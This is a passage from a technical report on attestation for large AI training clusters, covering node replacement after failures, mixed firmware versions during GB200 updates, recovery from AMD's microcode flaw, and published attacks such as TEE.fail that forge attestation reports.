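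Some of the reviewed protocols check only a sample of the devices. That may be enough to estimate the health of a sensor network, but not to justify releasing a cluster key. If one server out of 2,048 is hostile and the verifier checks a random tenth of the servers, it will miss the hostile one nine times out of ten.

NVIDIA's chips could not use SANA without changes, because SPDM's signatures cannot be combined this way. Software on each server would have to check the server's chips and sign a summary for them, and the verifier would then depend on that software. For 2,048 servers on a fast network, the lighter load on the verifier does not seem worth that dependence. Collective attestation was designed for weak devices and slow connections, whereas a training cluster can send every report to a pool of ordinary verifiers and keep the full results.

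## The Llama 3 training run: replacing failed nodes and attesting again

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100 GPUs, the same number as in the launch example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists what went wrong during 54 days of the run. The list shows how often an attested run of that size would have had to stop and perhaps admit a replacement node, but not how attestation would have performed, because this run was not attested.

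The job stopped 466 times. Meta planned 47 of the stops, for firmware upgrades and for changes to the configuration or dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every 3.1 hours:

| Cause | Unexpected interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 |
| Software bug | 54 |
| Other GPU faults | 48 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 |
| Unplanned maintenance of a server | 32 |
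| Network card | 7 |
| Everything else | 23 |

The paper attributes 58.7% of these interruptions to GPUs, but its counts give 64% (268 of 419). Each GPU has its own root of trust, so a server that returns from repair with a new GPU has a device identity that is new to the verifier.

Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three required significant work from engineers. The job still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

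### Larger clusters and faster recovery

Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figure of one failure every 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports one every 18 minutes at about 100,000 GPUs. Restarting the whole job at that size took Meta up to ten minutes, which would leave as little as eight of every 18 minutes (44%) for training.

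Their remedy was to divide the cluster into 12 replicas, each with 8,192 GPUs and a full copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its replica goes offline, and the other 11 continue. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, losing and restoring one replica stalled the whole job for about three minutes. For the rest of a ten-minute repair, 11 replicas keep working, so the share of useful time is

$$\frac{8 + 7 \times \frac{11}{12}}{18} \approx 0.80$$

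Meta ran the test at full size only once, and briefly, so the 80% is calculated rather than measured over weeks of training.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer training job on a smaller cluster than Llama 3's. ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs productive for up to 97% of the time. It keeps a few checked machines on standby. In tests on up to 1,024 machines, this made recovery up to 10.87 times faster than requeuing the whole job.

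*Leto* (2026) measured tens of seconds of recovery on 64 GPUs, even with spares that had already started part of the training software. At the failure rate it projects for larger clusters, 88 seconds per failure would take up about 10.6% of the total time. When recovery is this short, any delay from attestation would be easy to notice.

### Admitting a replacement

An attested version of the Llama 3 run could replace a server with these steps, which combine parts of the systems described earlier:

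1. The job's controller fences off the failed server. The membership service withdraws its certificate, and the other servers close their connections to it.
2. The key server sends the spare a nonce. The spare creates a key pair in its protected memory and returns evidence from its processor, GPUs, switches and network cards. The processor's report includes a hash of the new public key.
3. The verifier checks the evidence, the revocation status of each certificate and the inventory of machines that belong to the cluster. If everything passes, it issues a short-lived network certificate for the spare's public key.
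4. The membership service opens a new membership epoch. It publishes the new list of members, creates a new cluster key and encrypts that key separately for each of the 2,048 servers.
5. The key server gives the spare the key to the latest checkpoint.
6. The spare loads its share of the model, the servers rebuild their connections, and training resumes from the checkpoint.

Fencing has to come first because a server that looks dead may still be running with the cluster's keys in memory. About 10% of the incidents that Wan and colleagues counted in three months were hangs, in which the job makes no progress but nothing crashes. Finding the machine responsible can take hours, so ByteRobust removes a whole group of machines that work on the same copy of the model, for example eight when only one or two are faulty. The other six or seven still work, but each would need new attestation evidence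 before it could return.

A failed server taken away for repair may also have a healthy machine's weights and optimizer data on its drive. ByteRobust saves each machine's checkpoint in another machine's memory and on that machine's solid-state drive, so that the job doesn't have to fetch it from slow remote storage. An attested run would have to encrypt those backups with a key that is never written to the drive.

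*C8s* issues network certificates much as in step 3. Each workload creates a new key inside its confidential virtual machine and gets a certificate for that key only after its evidence passes verification. Machines then accept connections only from holders of these certificates.

Targon, a service that rents out GPUs belonging to independent owners, ties its virtual machines to an internet address instead. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) explains that the key server records the address when a virtual machine first passes attestation and rejects later requests from any other address. This makes it harder to start a copy of the encrypted disk elsewhere. But the owner also controls the local network and could give the same address to another machine, so a key in protected memory is a better identity. The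 address rule also permanently locks honest owners out of the virtual machine if their address changes.

In Meta's 100,000-GPU design, a returning replica copies the current weights from healthy replicas over HTTP and contributes a gradient of zero for that step, after which all the replicas have the same state. Because the weights never pass through storage, withholding a checkpoint key would not keep them from a bad machine. Each healthy server would instead have to check the returning machine's certificate itself before sending anything.

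### What two minutes would cost

Suppose that attestation and the change of keys leave the whole cluster idle for two minutes per replacement, and that every unexpected interruption needs one. Over the Llama 3 run, the delay comes to

$$419 \times 2\ \text{minutes} = 838\ \text{minutes} \approx 14\ \text{hours}$$

That is about 1% of the 54 days, or roughly $690,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. The true cost would probably be lower, since restarting after a software bug does not require a new server. Schambach and colleagues found that exchanging evidence took just over a second for a virtual machine with one GPU, so most of the two minutes would go to starting the confidential virtual machine and retrying failed checks.

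The same two-minute delay would waste much more of a larger cluster's time. With a failure every 18 minutes, the cluster would be idle 11% of the time. If only one of 12 replicas had to wait, the loss would fall to about 0.9%. Meta designed the replicas to deal with broken hardware, but they would also reduce the time lost to attestation.

### Spares attested in advance

A cold replacement starts only after the failure. In Meta's simplest version, the job returns all its GPUs to the company's private cloud and requests a new set, which can take five minutes. An attested run would also have to wait for the new machine to boot and pass its checks. The evidence would be fresh, though, because the machine would have taken its boot measurements only a few minutes earlier.

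A hot spare has already booted. ByteRobust tests each spare, installs the software and puts the machine in a low-power sleep. The training program runs up to a fixed barrier in the code, then polls the controller to check whether to continue. The barrier would be a natural place to release the cluster key, since the preparation before it needs neither the weights nor the training data. Giving spares the key earlier would save very little time and would give attackers more machines to steal it from.

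The drawback is that a spare that passes attestation on Monday and joins on Friday has a four-day-old verdict. The key server can partly fix this by sending a new nonce when the spare wakes up, which takes about a second. A valid reply shows that the machine is still there and still holds its key, but its boot measurements still date from Monday or earlier.

Rebooting a spare, unlike rebooting a working server, does not interrupt the job. An operator with four spares could restart one every six hours, so that none runs for more than about a day. The spares would then have more recent boot measurements than most of the servers they join, which may have been running for weeks.

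ByteRobust calculates how many standby machines to keep using the daily failure rate of a single machine. It assumes that machines fail independently and covers the 99th percentile of the number of failures, which is four for a job on 1,024 machines. Four standbys could not replace a group of eight machines removed together, so the job would wait for four more to start. Attestation can also remove many machines at once, because if the verifier stops accepting a firmware version, it rejects every spare with that version along with the failed server.

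The same machines may also leave and rejoin the cluster repeatedly. In a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to only seven servers. A verifier should treat each return as a new admission, because a technician may have changed parts or firmware in the meantime. The operator should also consider that someone might be causing the failures. An attacker with access to the data center can switch off a good server so that a spare they have tampered with replaces it. With 419 replacements, the Llama 3 run would have given an attacker that opportunity several times a day.

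### What a repeat check can find

A developer might also attest the servers that have not failed, instead of relying on the one-time check at startup that NVIDIA describes for servers answering users' requests. Whether checking them again would help depends on what has changed:

| Change since the last check | Would a repeat check find it? |
|---|---|
| The server rebooted with different software | Yes, because the measurements differ |
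| Someone swapped a GPU or network card | Yes, if the policy lists individual devices |
| The manufacturer revoked a certificate | Yes, if the verifier gets a current answer |
| The operator stopped accepting a firmware version | Yes, although the evidence is the same |
| An administrator started another program | Only if the system measures programs as they start |
| An intruder exploited a bug in the running kernel | No |
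| A GPU began to give wrong results | No |

Reboots and swapped parts rarely need a special check in synchronous training. Either one stops the job, and a rebooted server loses the keys in its protected memory, so it has to go through admission again. Repeat checks matter more for revoked certificates and newly rejected firmware, because neither disturbs a running server.

A verifier that has stored a server's original certificates and measurements could repeat its revocation requests and its comparison with current policy without contacting the server. It could do this every few minutes and send new nonces less often.

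Repeated checks do not catch an intruder who takes over a running kernel, because the boot measurements stay the same. A compromised virtual machine could therefore pass every round. Patidar and colleagues say Targon's repeated checks give real-time awareness of each machine's security, but that claim is too strong for this kind of attack.

### Measuring software after boot

*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) points out that attestation at launch is limiting for full virtual machines, because they load kernels, drivers and programs later. A virtual TPM can record these in its registers as they load. A repeat check would then reveal a new program, but not code that an intruder had injected directly into the memory of an approved program.

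*C8s* has the same gap with container images, the packages that hold a job's software, because machines download them after the launch measurement. One remedy is to include a list of permitted image hashes in the measured configuration. Another is to include only the customer's public key and accept any image the customer has signed.

The choice matters for training because the code changes often. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 restarts for changes to code or data in three months, 17% of all incidents on ByteDance's platform. With a list of hashes, each new version of the code would need a new measured configuration. A signature avoids that, but whoever controls the signing key can then run anything on the cluster, including a program that copies the weights.

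ByteRobust holds back non-urgent code changes until the next failure stops the job, or for 24 hours by default if nothing fails. As a compromise, reviewers could use that time to read the new code and approve its hash.

### Check intervals and expiring credentials

Targon checks each machine about every 72 minutes:

1. A validator, one of several independent parties that check the machines, sends a new nonce.
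2. The virtual machine collects a signed report on its GPUs and puts it in the user-data field of the processor's report, along with other details of the machine.
3. The validator passes the result to Targon's key server, which has Intel verify the processor's report. The key server checks the measurements and the GPU report itself.
4. A machine that passes remains eligible for work. One that fails goes offline immediately, and Targon moves its jobs elsewhere.

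When one report contains the other, a single signature covers both. The verifier still relies on the software in the virtual machine to query the right GPUs.

Checking 2,048 servers every 72 minutes would mean about 142 checks every five minutes, well below Intel's standard limit of 1,000 requests. False alarms are the bigger problem. If 0.08% of healthy servers fail each round, as in the launch example, the cluster would have about 33 false failures a day, while the Llama 3 run had fewer than eight real interruptions a day. Removing a machine at once may be reasonable for Targon, which can move a customer's job to another machine, but a training run should retry a check that times out before it stops thousands of GPUs.

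An operator could also require new evidence from every server whenever the job stops, which would add little idle time. The Llama 3 job stopped every 2.8 hours on average, counting planned interruptions, and the servers had to reconnect each time. The stops come at irregular intervals, so the operator would still need a timer for long stretches without one.

Expiring credentials can cut off a server that misses an attestation check, as with the short-lived tokens in the launch example, but servers normally check a certificate only when they open an encrypted connection. Training software opens its connections at the start of a job and keeps them open, so a server whose certificate has expired could continue to receive gradients until the next restart. To prevent this, the other servers would have to close the connection or change the session keys when the certificate expires.

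### Checkpoint keys that depend on attestation

The AI chip maker Graphcore and Microsoft designed a system in which a job must pass attestation again before it can read its own checkpoints. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes the system for several parties that train a model together, such as a model developer and the owners of the training data. A security chip next to the AI chips acts as the root of trust.

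Each time the job starts or resumes, a new epoch begins with a new checkpoint key. To resume in epoch 6 from a checkpoint saved in epoch 5, the system works like this:

1. The security chip prepares a clean environment and signs a report. The report covers the chip's configuration, the program, the identities of all parties, and the epoch and checkpoint from which the job wants to resume.
2. Each party checks the report. If it agrees, it encrypts two secret random numbers for that security chip. One is the number it contributed in epoch 5, and the other is new.
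3. The security chip combines the old numbers to recover the key for the saved checkpoint, and the new ones to make the key for epoch 6.

The key for epoch $e$ is

$$k_e = \mathrm{KDF}(s_{1,e},\, s_{2,e},\, \ldots,\, s_{n,e})$$

where $s_{p,e}$ is the secret number from party $p$, and KDF is a key derivation function, which turns secrets into an encryption key. The key stays unpredictable as long as at least one party chose its number at random and kept it secret. Because recovering an old key takes every party's number, each of them can refuse to let the job resume on a machine that it does not trust.

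That veto would demand a lot of the parties in a run like Llama 3's. They could go offline after sending their numbers, but only until the next interruption, about three hours later. In practice each party would need an automatic key server, and an outage at any party would stop the job. If a party permanently lost its number for an epoch, nobody could read the checkpoints from that epoch. Splitting a backup key among several parties, as CCF does for disaster recovery, would reduce that risk but weaken the veto.

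The design also does not guarantee that the job resumes from the latest checkpoint. A hostile host could supply an older, correctly encrypted checkpoint, and the run would lose the training done since then. Vaswani and colleagues note that preventing this requires trusted storage that persists across restarts. A small CCF service could provide it by recording the number and hash of each new checkpoint. The parties' key servers would compare the signed report with that record before releasing their numbers.

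The hardware existed, but Vaswani and colleagues had not yet implemented secure resumption. Their prototype ran on one AI chip, and the links between chips had no encryption. The prototype therefore shows how such keys could work, but not that the scheme would keep up with a cluster that fails every few hours.

### Going back to a trusted checkpoint

Suppose a server passes a check at noon and fails one at 1:12 p.m. because its measurements are wrong. Every training step in between used its gradients, so every checkpoint saved in that time may be affected by whatever it sent.

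*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes an accidental version of this problem. A faulty node can keep running while it produces invalid numbers, which spread to the weights and then to the saved checkpoints. The training software checks every worker for such numbers and, when it finds them, stops the job and replaces the node. This check would miss ordinary-looking numbers sent by a hostile server.

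The cautious response is to discard all work since noon. On 16,384 GPUs, 72 minutes of work costs about $59,000. With one check a day, the loss could reach $1.2 million, which is a strong reason to check more often. The operator also needs a checkpoint from before noon. Meta's 100,000-GPU design saves one to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. At that rate, the operator would need to keep at least the last three or four checkpoints, and more to allow time for an investigation.

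Noon may not be early enough. An intruder in the kernel could have passed several checks before making a change that showed up in the measurements. If the check failed because the manufacturer had revoked a stolen key, the theft may have happened weeks earlier. The operator should go back to the last checkpoint before the earliest plausible compromise. Going back to the last successful check is reasonable only if that check would have caught the problem, such as a swapped part.

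Once the operator has discarded a checkpoint, the key server should not release that checkpoint's key again. Otherwise a hostile host could restore the suspect weights after the next failure, and they would still decrypt correctly. In Graphcore's design, the parties could enforce this themselves because the signed report identifies the checkpoint.

Rerunning the suspect steps can also help the investigation. Wan and colleagues mention that ByteDance's engineers sometimes go back several steps after a code change and confirm that the training loss matches the earlier run bit for bit. If a run is that reproducible, an operator could do the rerun on trusted servers and compare the resulting weights with the discarded ones. Identical weights would show that the suspect server had not altered the model during those steps, although it could still have copied the weights and training data.

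## Updating firmware in a GB200 cluster: when versions are mixed

Operators also change the measurements of healthy servers whenever they install new firmware. Freezing every version until a run ends is rarely practical. NVIDIA (2026) published six releases for its DGX GB200 racks between June 2025 and March 2026, about one every eight weeks. The March release, version 1.3.6, fixed a fault that could hang the GPU driver after about 67 days of continuous operation. If operators had installed no updates during a three-month run, this fault might have stopped it, unless earlier failures had already restarted the machines.

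### What one release contains

A release is a list of versions that NVIDIA has tested together. These are the main firmware entries for version 1.3.6, with the packages that come with a manifest of reference values:

| Part | Version | Package with a manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tray: GPUs | 97.00.B9.00.99 or .98, depending on the GPU | Compute |
| Compute tray: processor startup firmware | 02.04.14 | Compute |
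| Compute tray: management controller | GB200Nvl-25.06-A | Compute controller |
| Switch tray: management controller | 88.0002.1336 | Switch controller |
| Switch tray: FPGA | 0.1A | Switch controller |
| Switch tray: processor startup firmware | 0ACTV_00.01.022 | Switch BIOS |
| Switch tray: NVSwitch chips | 35_2014_1974 | NVSwitch |
| Switch tray: CPLDs, small configurable logic chips | Four versions | None listed |
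| Switch tray: NVOS operating system | 25.02.2553 | None listed |

The roots of trust also have firmware, which is version 01.04.0031 on the compute trays and 01.04.0026 on the switch trays. A policy that required the same version on both would reject a rack that matched NVIDIA's list.

An update often changes only part of a firmware package. In NVIDIA's compute package, only the GPU firmware's version number differs between releases 1.3.2 and 1.3.6. The other components should therefore match the manifests of both releases, and only the GPUs' measurements should show which release a compute tray has.

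The lists do not always agree. For GB300 racks, NVIDIA (2026) pairs release 1.0.6 with ConnectX-8 firmware 40.47.2526. NVIDIA's *Spectrum-X Solution Stack*, a list of versions tested with the company's Ethernet equipment, pairs the same release with 40.48.1120. An operator who wants exactly one approved version therefore has to choose which list to follow.

### Why a healthy tray can fail attestation

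NVIDIA organizes the switch tray's reference values by update package, so there are three sets. One covers the management controller and the FPGA, another the processor's startup firmware, and the last the NVSwitch chips. These values describe a tray that has finished updating. A tray can fail in the middle of an update in at least three ways:

- The management controller has new firmware and the FPGA still has the old version. The new manifest rejects the FPGA, and the old manifest rejects the controller. The tray passes only if both releases happen to contain the same FPGA firmware.
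- One NVSwitch chip has new firmware and the other does not. A single set of values covers both chips, because NVIDIA expects them to differ only briefly during updates.
- A part has new firmware in one flash memory and old firmware in the other. The manifest gives the same value for both copies.

An attacker who altered the spare copy of some firmware would also cause a mismatch between the two memories. The verifier can often distinguish tampering from an update by comparing each measurement with the manifests of both releases. If every measurement matches one release or the other, the tray is probably being updated. A measurement that matches neither needs investigation. But an attacker could also install a genuine old version with a known flaw, so the verifier should attribute mixed versions to an update only during a scheduled one, and should withhold keys until the tray matches one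 complete release.

The operator should request signed measurements after every update, whatever the update tool reports, because the tool's report is a weak substitute for them. NVIDIA's *Simultaneously Updating the Firmware for Separate Rack Trays* includes a sample listing in which the tool marks root-of-trust firmware 01.04.0000 as up to date, although the package contains the older version 01.03.0235. The tool apparently accepts any version at least as new as the one in the package. A verifier that compared hashes with that package's manifest would reject the tray. The GB200 release notes describe the opposite problem, in which an update succeeds but a full log file leaves its status as "critical."

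Repairs can also make attestation fail. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA permanently switches off faulty memory channels to return the GPU to service. This changes the GPU's measurements, and drivers before version 550.127.05 do not recognize the change, so attestation fails. Memory faults caused 72 of the Llama 3 run's interruptions, so a large attested run with an old driver could plausibly have this problem. NVIDIA advises customers to show its notice to their security teams and to upgrade the driver. Upgrading is the better remedy, because a team that learns to dismiss measurement mismatches may also dismiss one caused by a real attack.

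### Versions on hold and updates without a way back

An operator also needs to know which versions work together and which ones NVIDIA still approves. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists supported combinations of GPU, GPU firmware, driver and confidential mode. Installation order also matters. According to NVIDIA's *Version 580.126.16(Linux)*, that driver does not start on certain Hopper GPUs with old firmware, so updating the driver first would disable them.

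The matrix also lists the status of each version's manifest, which can be a hold. NVIDIA signs each manifest with a certificate that it can revoke. Under the usual certificate standard, a hold is a revocation that the issuer can later lift or make permanent. NVIDIA's verifier adds a warning to its result when it finds a certificate on hold. For an ordinary revocation, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that the driver or GPU firmware is no longer usable and that users must switch to another version.

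A hold can therefore change the attestation result for thousands of GPUs overnight, even though nothing on them has changed. The operator should decide in advance how to respond. One reasonable rule is to refuse new members running the held firmware version, but keep existing members for a few days while investigating why it was held.

NVIDIA keeps old versions in its catalog after releasing new ones. A sample listing on the IETF page about NVIDIA's manifest service still includes driver 535.104.05, which is several generations behind the 580 series. A match with a genuine manifest shows that NVIDIA once released that version, so the operator's policy has to specify which versions are still acceptable.

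Manufacturers can also stop a device from loading old firmware. They give each release a security version number, which goes up only when the release fixes a security flaw. The device stores the lowest number it will accept, often in fuses. This rollback protection stops an intruder from reinstalling a flawed version, but also means an operator can't undo a bad update.

NVIDIA does not support downgrading HGX Hopper firmware from version 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier. It gives no reason, but rollback protection is one possible explanation. In August 2025, NVIDIA made 1.8.0 the minimum for confidential computing on the H100 and H200 with its newest driver, so customers who wanted that driver had to install an update they had no supported way to reverse. For the GB200, NVIDIA currently supports moving between releases 1.3.2 and 1.3.6 in both directions.

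### Two days of mixed versions

Suppose a cluster has 2,048 GB200 nodes, and the operator updates 1% of them at a time. Each batch takes half an hour, including the restart and new attestation. The whole update takes

$$100 \times 0.5\ \text{hours} = 50\ \text{hours}$$

so the cluster has mixed versions for two days. One percent is about 20 nodes, slightly more than the 18 in a rack.

Half an hour is an optimistic estimate, because NVIDIA's estimates for the parts of one switch tray add up to 38.5 minutes before the final power cycle. At that rate, the update would take at least 64 hours. NVIDIA's *NVLink Switch Firmware Upgrade* describes an automated procedure that waits up to 120 minutes for a switch to finish. If every batch took that long, the cluster would have mixed versions for more than eight days.

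The operator should also update whole racks, even if that makes the batches uneven, because mixing versions between racks is safer than mixing them within one. NVIDIA warns in its GB200 notes that restarting only some switch trays can break NVLink traffic, and during certain workloads can leave GPUs unusable until someone power-cycles the rack. For release 1.3.10, NVIDIA requires every node and switch in a rack to have release 1.3.2 or later, because a partly updated rack might behave unpredictably.

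Synchronous training loses more time to a gradual update than to updating every node at once, because each batch changes which nodes are in the job. If every change idles the cluster for two minutes, as in the Llama 3 example, 100 changes idle it for about 3.3 hours. Running with 1% fewer nodes for 50 hours loses the equivalent of another half hour, or more if a missing node also idles others that share its copy of the model. Updating all the nodes together would idle the cluster for only half an hour plus one restart.

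A bad update could disable every node, so it is safer to update gradually. Google automatically halts failing rollouts, which relies on catching the problem while it is small. A training operator could get much of that protection by first updating a few spare racks, running a test job on them for a day, and then stopping the main run once to update the rest. The operator would need to update more than 100 racks in parallel and have enough staff to repair those that do not come back online.

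### Three policies for the verifier

The operator's policy determines how much time attestation adds to a gradual update. The strictest policy allows only one version. Whichever version the operator chooses, nodes with the other one cannot rejoin after a restart. On average, half the cluster is idle over the 50 hours, which loses as much computing time as stopping all of it for 25 hours. This assumes that the job can run on any number of nodes and that its speed is proportional to that number. An exact policy works much better when the operator updates everything during one stop and changes the policy at the same time.

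A minimum security version avoids the idle time if both releases meet the minimum. An ordinary bug fix does not raise the security version, so the old and new releases both pass. But the old release remains acceptable until somebody raises the minimum, and a future release will pass before the operator has tested it. The verifier also has to find the security version in signed evidence. As the ConnectX-9 example showed, a device may measure this value without the manufacturer publishing a reference for it.

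Ordinary version numbers are a poor substitute, because they can go down. In release 1.0.6 for the GB300, issued in March, NVIDIA returned the processor's startup firmware to an earlier version, apparently because the later one made processor cores lock up more often. The release notes give the restored version as 02.05.05 in one place and 02.05.06 in another. By July, NVIDIA's *DGX GBx00_Bx00_SPOD_NMC 2.3.1* (2026) listed 2.05.21 with release 1.0.10. A verifier that refused any decrease would have rejected release 1.0.6, even though it was NVIDIA's latest at the time.

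The third policy accepts a set of versions, each with a deadline. The operator adds the new release before the update starts and gives the old one 72 hours, which leaves 22 hours for nodes that need repair. The set should contain complete releases. If the verifier approved old and new versions separately for the switch tray's management controller, FPGA, startup firmware and NVSwitch firmware, it would accept

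$$2^4 = 16$$

combinations, although NVIDIA tested only two of them as complete releases.

| Policy | Training time lost, beyond the update itself | How long old firmware can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one version | About 25 hours in a gradual update; almost none if all nodes update together | Not at all, if the policy names the new version from the start |
| Minimum security version | None if both versions meet the minimum | Until the operator raises the minimum |
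| Allowed releases with a deadline | None, except for nodes that miss the deadline | 72 hours |

For planned updates, accepting a set of firmware versions until a deadline seems best, combined with a minimum security version that no exception can override. If 30 nodes are still waiting for repair after 72 hours, though, the operator will be tempted to extend the deadline, and each extension also lets a compromised node with old firmware stay in the cluster. Requiring a second party, such as another member of a CCF service, to approve extensions would make it harder to grant them casually.

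### A fix that cannot wait

Operators can't choose a comfortable update deadline when there is a serious security flaw. AMD's 2025 microcode flaw is an example. It didn't affect the Arm-based processors in GB200 racks, but it would apply to a cluster of eight-GPU servers with AMD processors, like one version of the launch example.

Microcode is a layer of instructions inside a processor that the manufacturer can patch. AMD's processors check for AMD's signature before accepting a patch. Security researchers at Google found that this check relied on AES-CMAC, which is unsuitable for this purpose when an attacker knows its key. AMD had used an example key from a public standard, so the researchers could forge patches that the processor accepted. They demonstrated this by making the instruction that supplies random numbers always return 4. An attacker needed administrator access to the host,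 but confidential virtual machines are supposed to be safe even from attackers with that access.

Google reported the flaw on September 25, 2024. AMD gave customers a fix on December 17, and the companies disclosed the flaw on February 3, 2025. During the 131 days between the report and the disclosure, a vulnerable server could answer a fresh nonce with a valid signature and approved measurements, and most verifiers lacked the information to reject it.

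Recovering trust took several steps:

1. AMD released corrected microcode and, for some platforms, new firmware for the security processor that signs the evidence.
2. Server makers put these into updates for their own machines.
3. The operator installed the update and rebooted each server, which AMD required before the server could prove it had the fix.
4. The server's evidence then contained a higher security version, signed with a key that depends on that version. AMD designed the keys so that older firmware cannot derive the key for a newer version.
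5. The owner of the verifier raised the minimum, and evidence from servers without the fix stopped passing.

Intel calls this kind of process TCB recovery. The TCB, or trusted computing base, is all the hardware and firmware that a system's security depends on.

Manufacturers differ on the last step. AMD reports the version and lets the customer choose the minimum. Intel publishes signed lists that label each level as up to date or out of date, and customers can use a new list around the day of disclosure or wait for a later one. A customer whose policy requires "up to date" in effect lets Intel set the deadline. NVIDIA can force a firmware update for its GPUs by revoking the certificate behind a manifest. A developer who uses all three companies' products may face three different deadlines for one server.

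If the operator raised the minimum firmware version before installing the fix, a job like Llama 3's would continue until its next interruption, about three hours later. Every server would then fail attestation, and the job could not resume. The operator should prepare the update first, even if that takes a day, and restrict host administrators' access in the meantime.

The operator can then save a checkpoint, stop the job and update everything. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* gives 63 to 85 minutes for the processor tray of an eight-GPU server and another 10.5 minutes for the GPU tray. At the slower speed, updating every server at once would stop the job for about 96 minutes, or 0.12% of a 54-day run. Updating in 100 successive batches would take 159 hours, leaving some vulnerable servers in the cluster for nearly a week. Stopping the run is easily worth it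 to fix a flaw that could expose the weights, provided the operator has first tested the fix on a few servers.

An operator with early access to a fix has time for an ordinary gradual update. Customers who received AMD's fix in December had 48 days before the public announcement. The developer renting the cluster might not have known the reason for the update, in which case it could not have set a matching minimum firmware version until February.

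### One stale node

A node is stale if its last accepted evidence is too old or its firmware is no longer acceptable. If only the evidence is too old, a new check may be enough. After a disclosure like AMD's, the verifier can find the stale nodes within minutes by searching its stored evidence for vulnerable firmware versions.

Even one stale node can expose everything the cluster key protects, including checkpoints that the 2,047 patched nodes saved.

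How quickly the risk falls during a gradual update depends on what the attacker can reach. If a fraction $f$ of the nodes has the fix and an intruder controls $m$ nodes at random, the chance that at least one of the intruder's nodes is still vulnerable is about

$$1 - f^m$$

With 90% of the nodes patched, an intruder who gets into one node at random has a 10% chance of reaching an unpatched one, and an intruder who gets into five has a 41% chance of reaching at least one. An administrator at the cloud provider who can reach every host can choose an unpatched node, so the risk from that administrator does not fall until every node has the fix.

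As in CCF, the operator has to remove nodes before changing keys. Every stale node should be removed or updated first. The operator should then start a new membership epoch and give the new cluster key only to nodes that have passed the new policy. The connection between a Hopper server's processor and its GPUs also needs new keys. In Protected PCIe mode, customers can get these only by shutting down the confidential virtual machine and starting it again. The reboot for a processor fix already does this.

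The remaining nodes also have to close their open connections to the stale node, since these can outlast its certificate. During a planned update, the operator can set every old node's certificate to expire at the policy's deadline and close its connections then. For an urgent fix, it is safest to stop the job, because that ends every connection at once and lets the verifier check all 2,048 nodes against the same policy before any receives the new key.

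## TEE.fail: what one stolen attestation key does to a cluster

Every check described so far assumes that the attacker lacks the key that signs the evidence. On October 28, 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik disclosed an attack that steals such a key from an Intel server with fully updated firmware. They named it TEE.fail, after trusted execution environments, the general term for enclaves and confidential virtual machines.

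### What the researchers showed

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recovered secrets by observing the encrypted traffic between a processor and its memory. The attack requires physical access to a server and control of its operating system. Their equipment cost less than $1,000 secondhand. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000, which made such attacks seem feasible only for someone with a laboratory.

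The team tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and AMD's Zen 5 EPYC processors. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists fourth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors.

The most serious results were on Intel's processors. The team extracted the key a server uses to certify its attestation keys, and used it to certify one they had made themselves. They could then sign SGX or TDX reports on any machine, with any measurements they liked. Verification would show a valid certificate chain to Intel and a status of "UpToDate", leaving no grounds to reject the report.

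On AMD's processors, the team extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, even though AMD had added a feature to hide the encrypted memory from the host. The same attack could expose a training node's private network key. But it did not extract the key that signs AMD's attestation reports, so it did not let the team forge them.

TEE.fail also defeats GPU attestation without breaking a GPU. In an attack on dstack, Phala Network's software for running containers in Intel's confidential virtual machines, the team used a forged Intel report to present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. Two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without protection. Composite evidence from eight-GPU servers has the same weakness, because the link to the GPUs depends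 on the processor's report.

Intel replied that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. NVIDIA had taken a similar position two months before the disclosure. Nertney and Mandakolathur include basic physical attacks in NVIDIA's threat model but exclude "sophisticated physical attacks."

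Excluding these attacks is reasonable for a guarded data center, but the attestation evidence doesn't show whether a server is in one. Intel also can't fix the problem with an update. It told the researchers that microcode cannot change how these processors encrypt memory. Intel's older SGX design for personal computers resisted this kind of attack but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up that resistance in the server version to protect up to a terabyte.

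### Forged reports without physical access

In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) described an attack that needs no physical access. It uses only software to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan, the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host, including its firmware, but confidential virtual machines are supposed to withstand an attacker with that control.

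AMD derives the secret for each firmware version from the one above it:

$$s_{v-1} = H(s_v), \qquad s_{255} = \text{root secret}$$

Here $v$ is the security version and $H$ is a one-way hash function. Firmware at version 10 can compute the secrets for versions 9 and below, but not for version 11. This is why a verifier can normally recover from a firmware flaw by raising its minimum version. Someone with the root secret can compute every value in the chain, so they can forge a report for any version, including one AMD has not released yet.

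A higher minimum therefore does not protect Milan processors against this attack. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan and make no claim about later generations. A developer who does not trust the cloud provider's administrators should have the verifier reject Milan altogether, because an administrator could carry out the attack remotely, however well the server room is guarded.

### Admitting a machine nobody has seen

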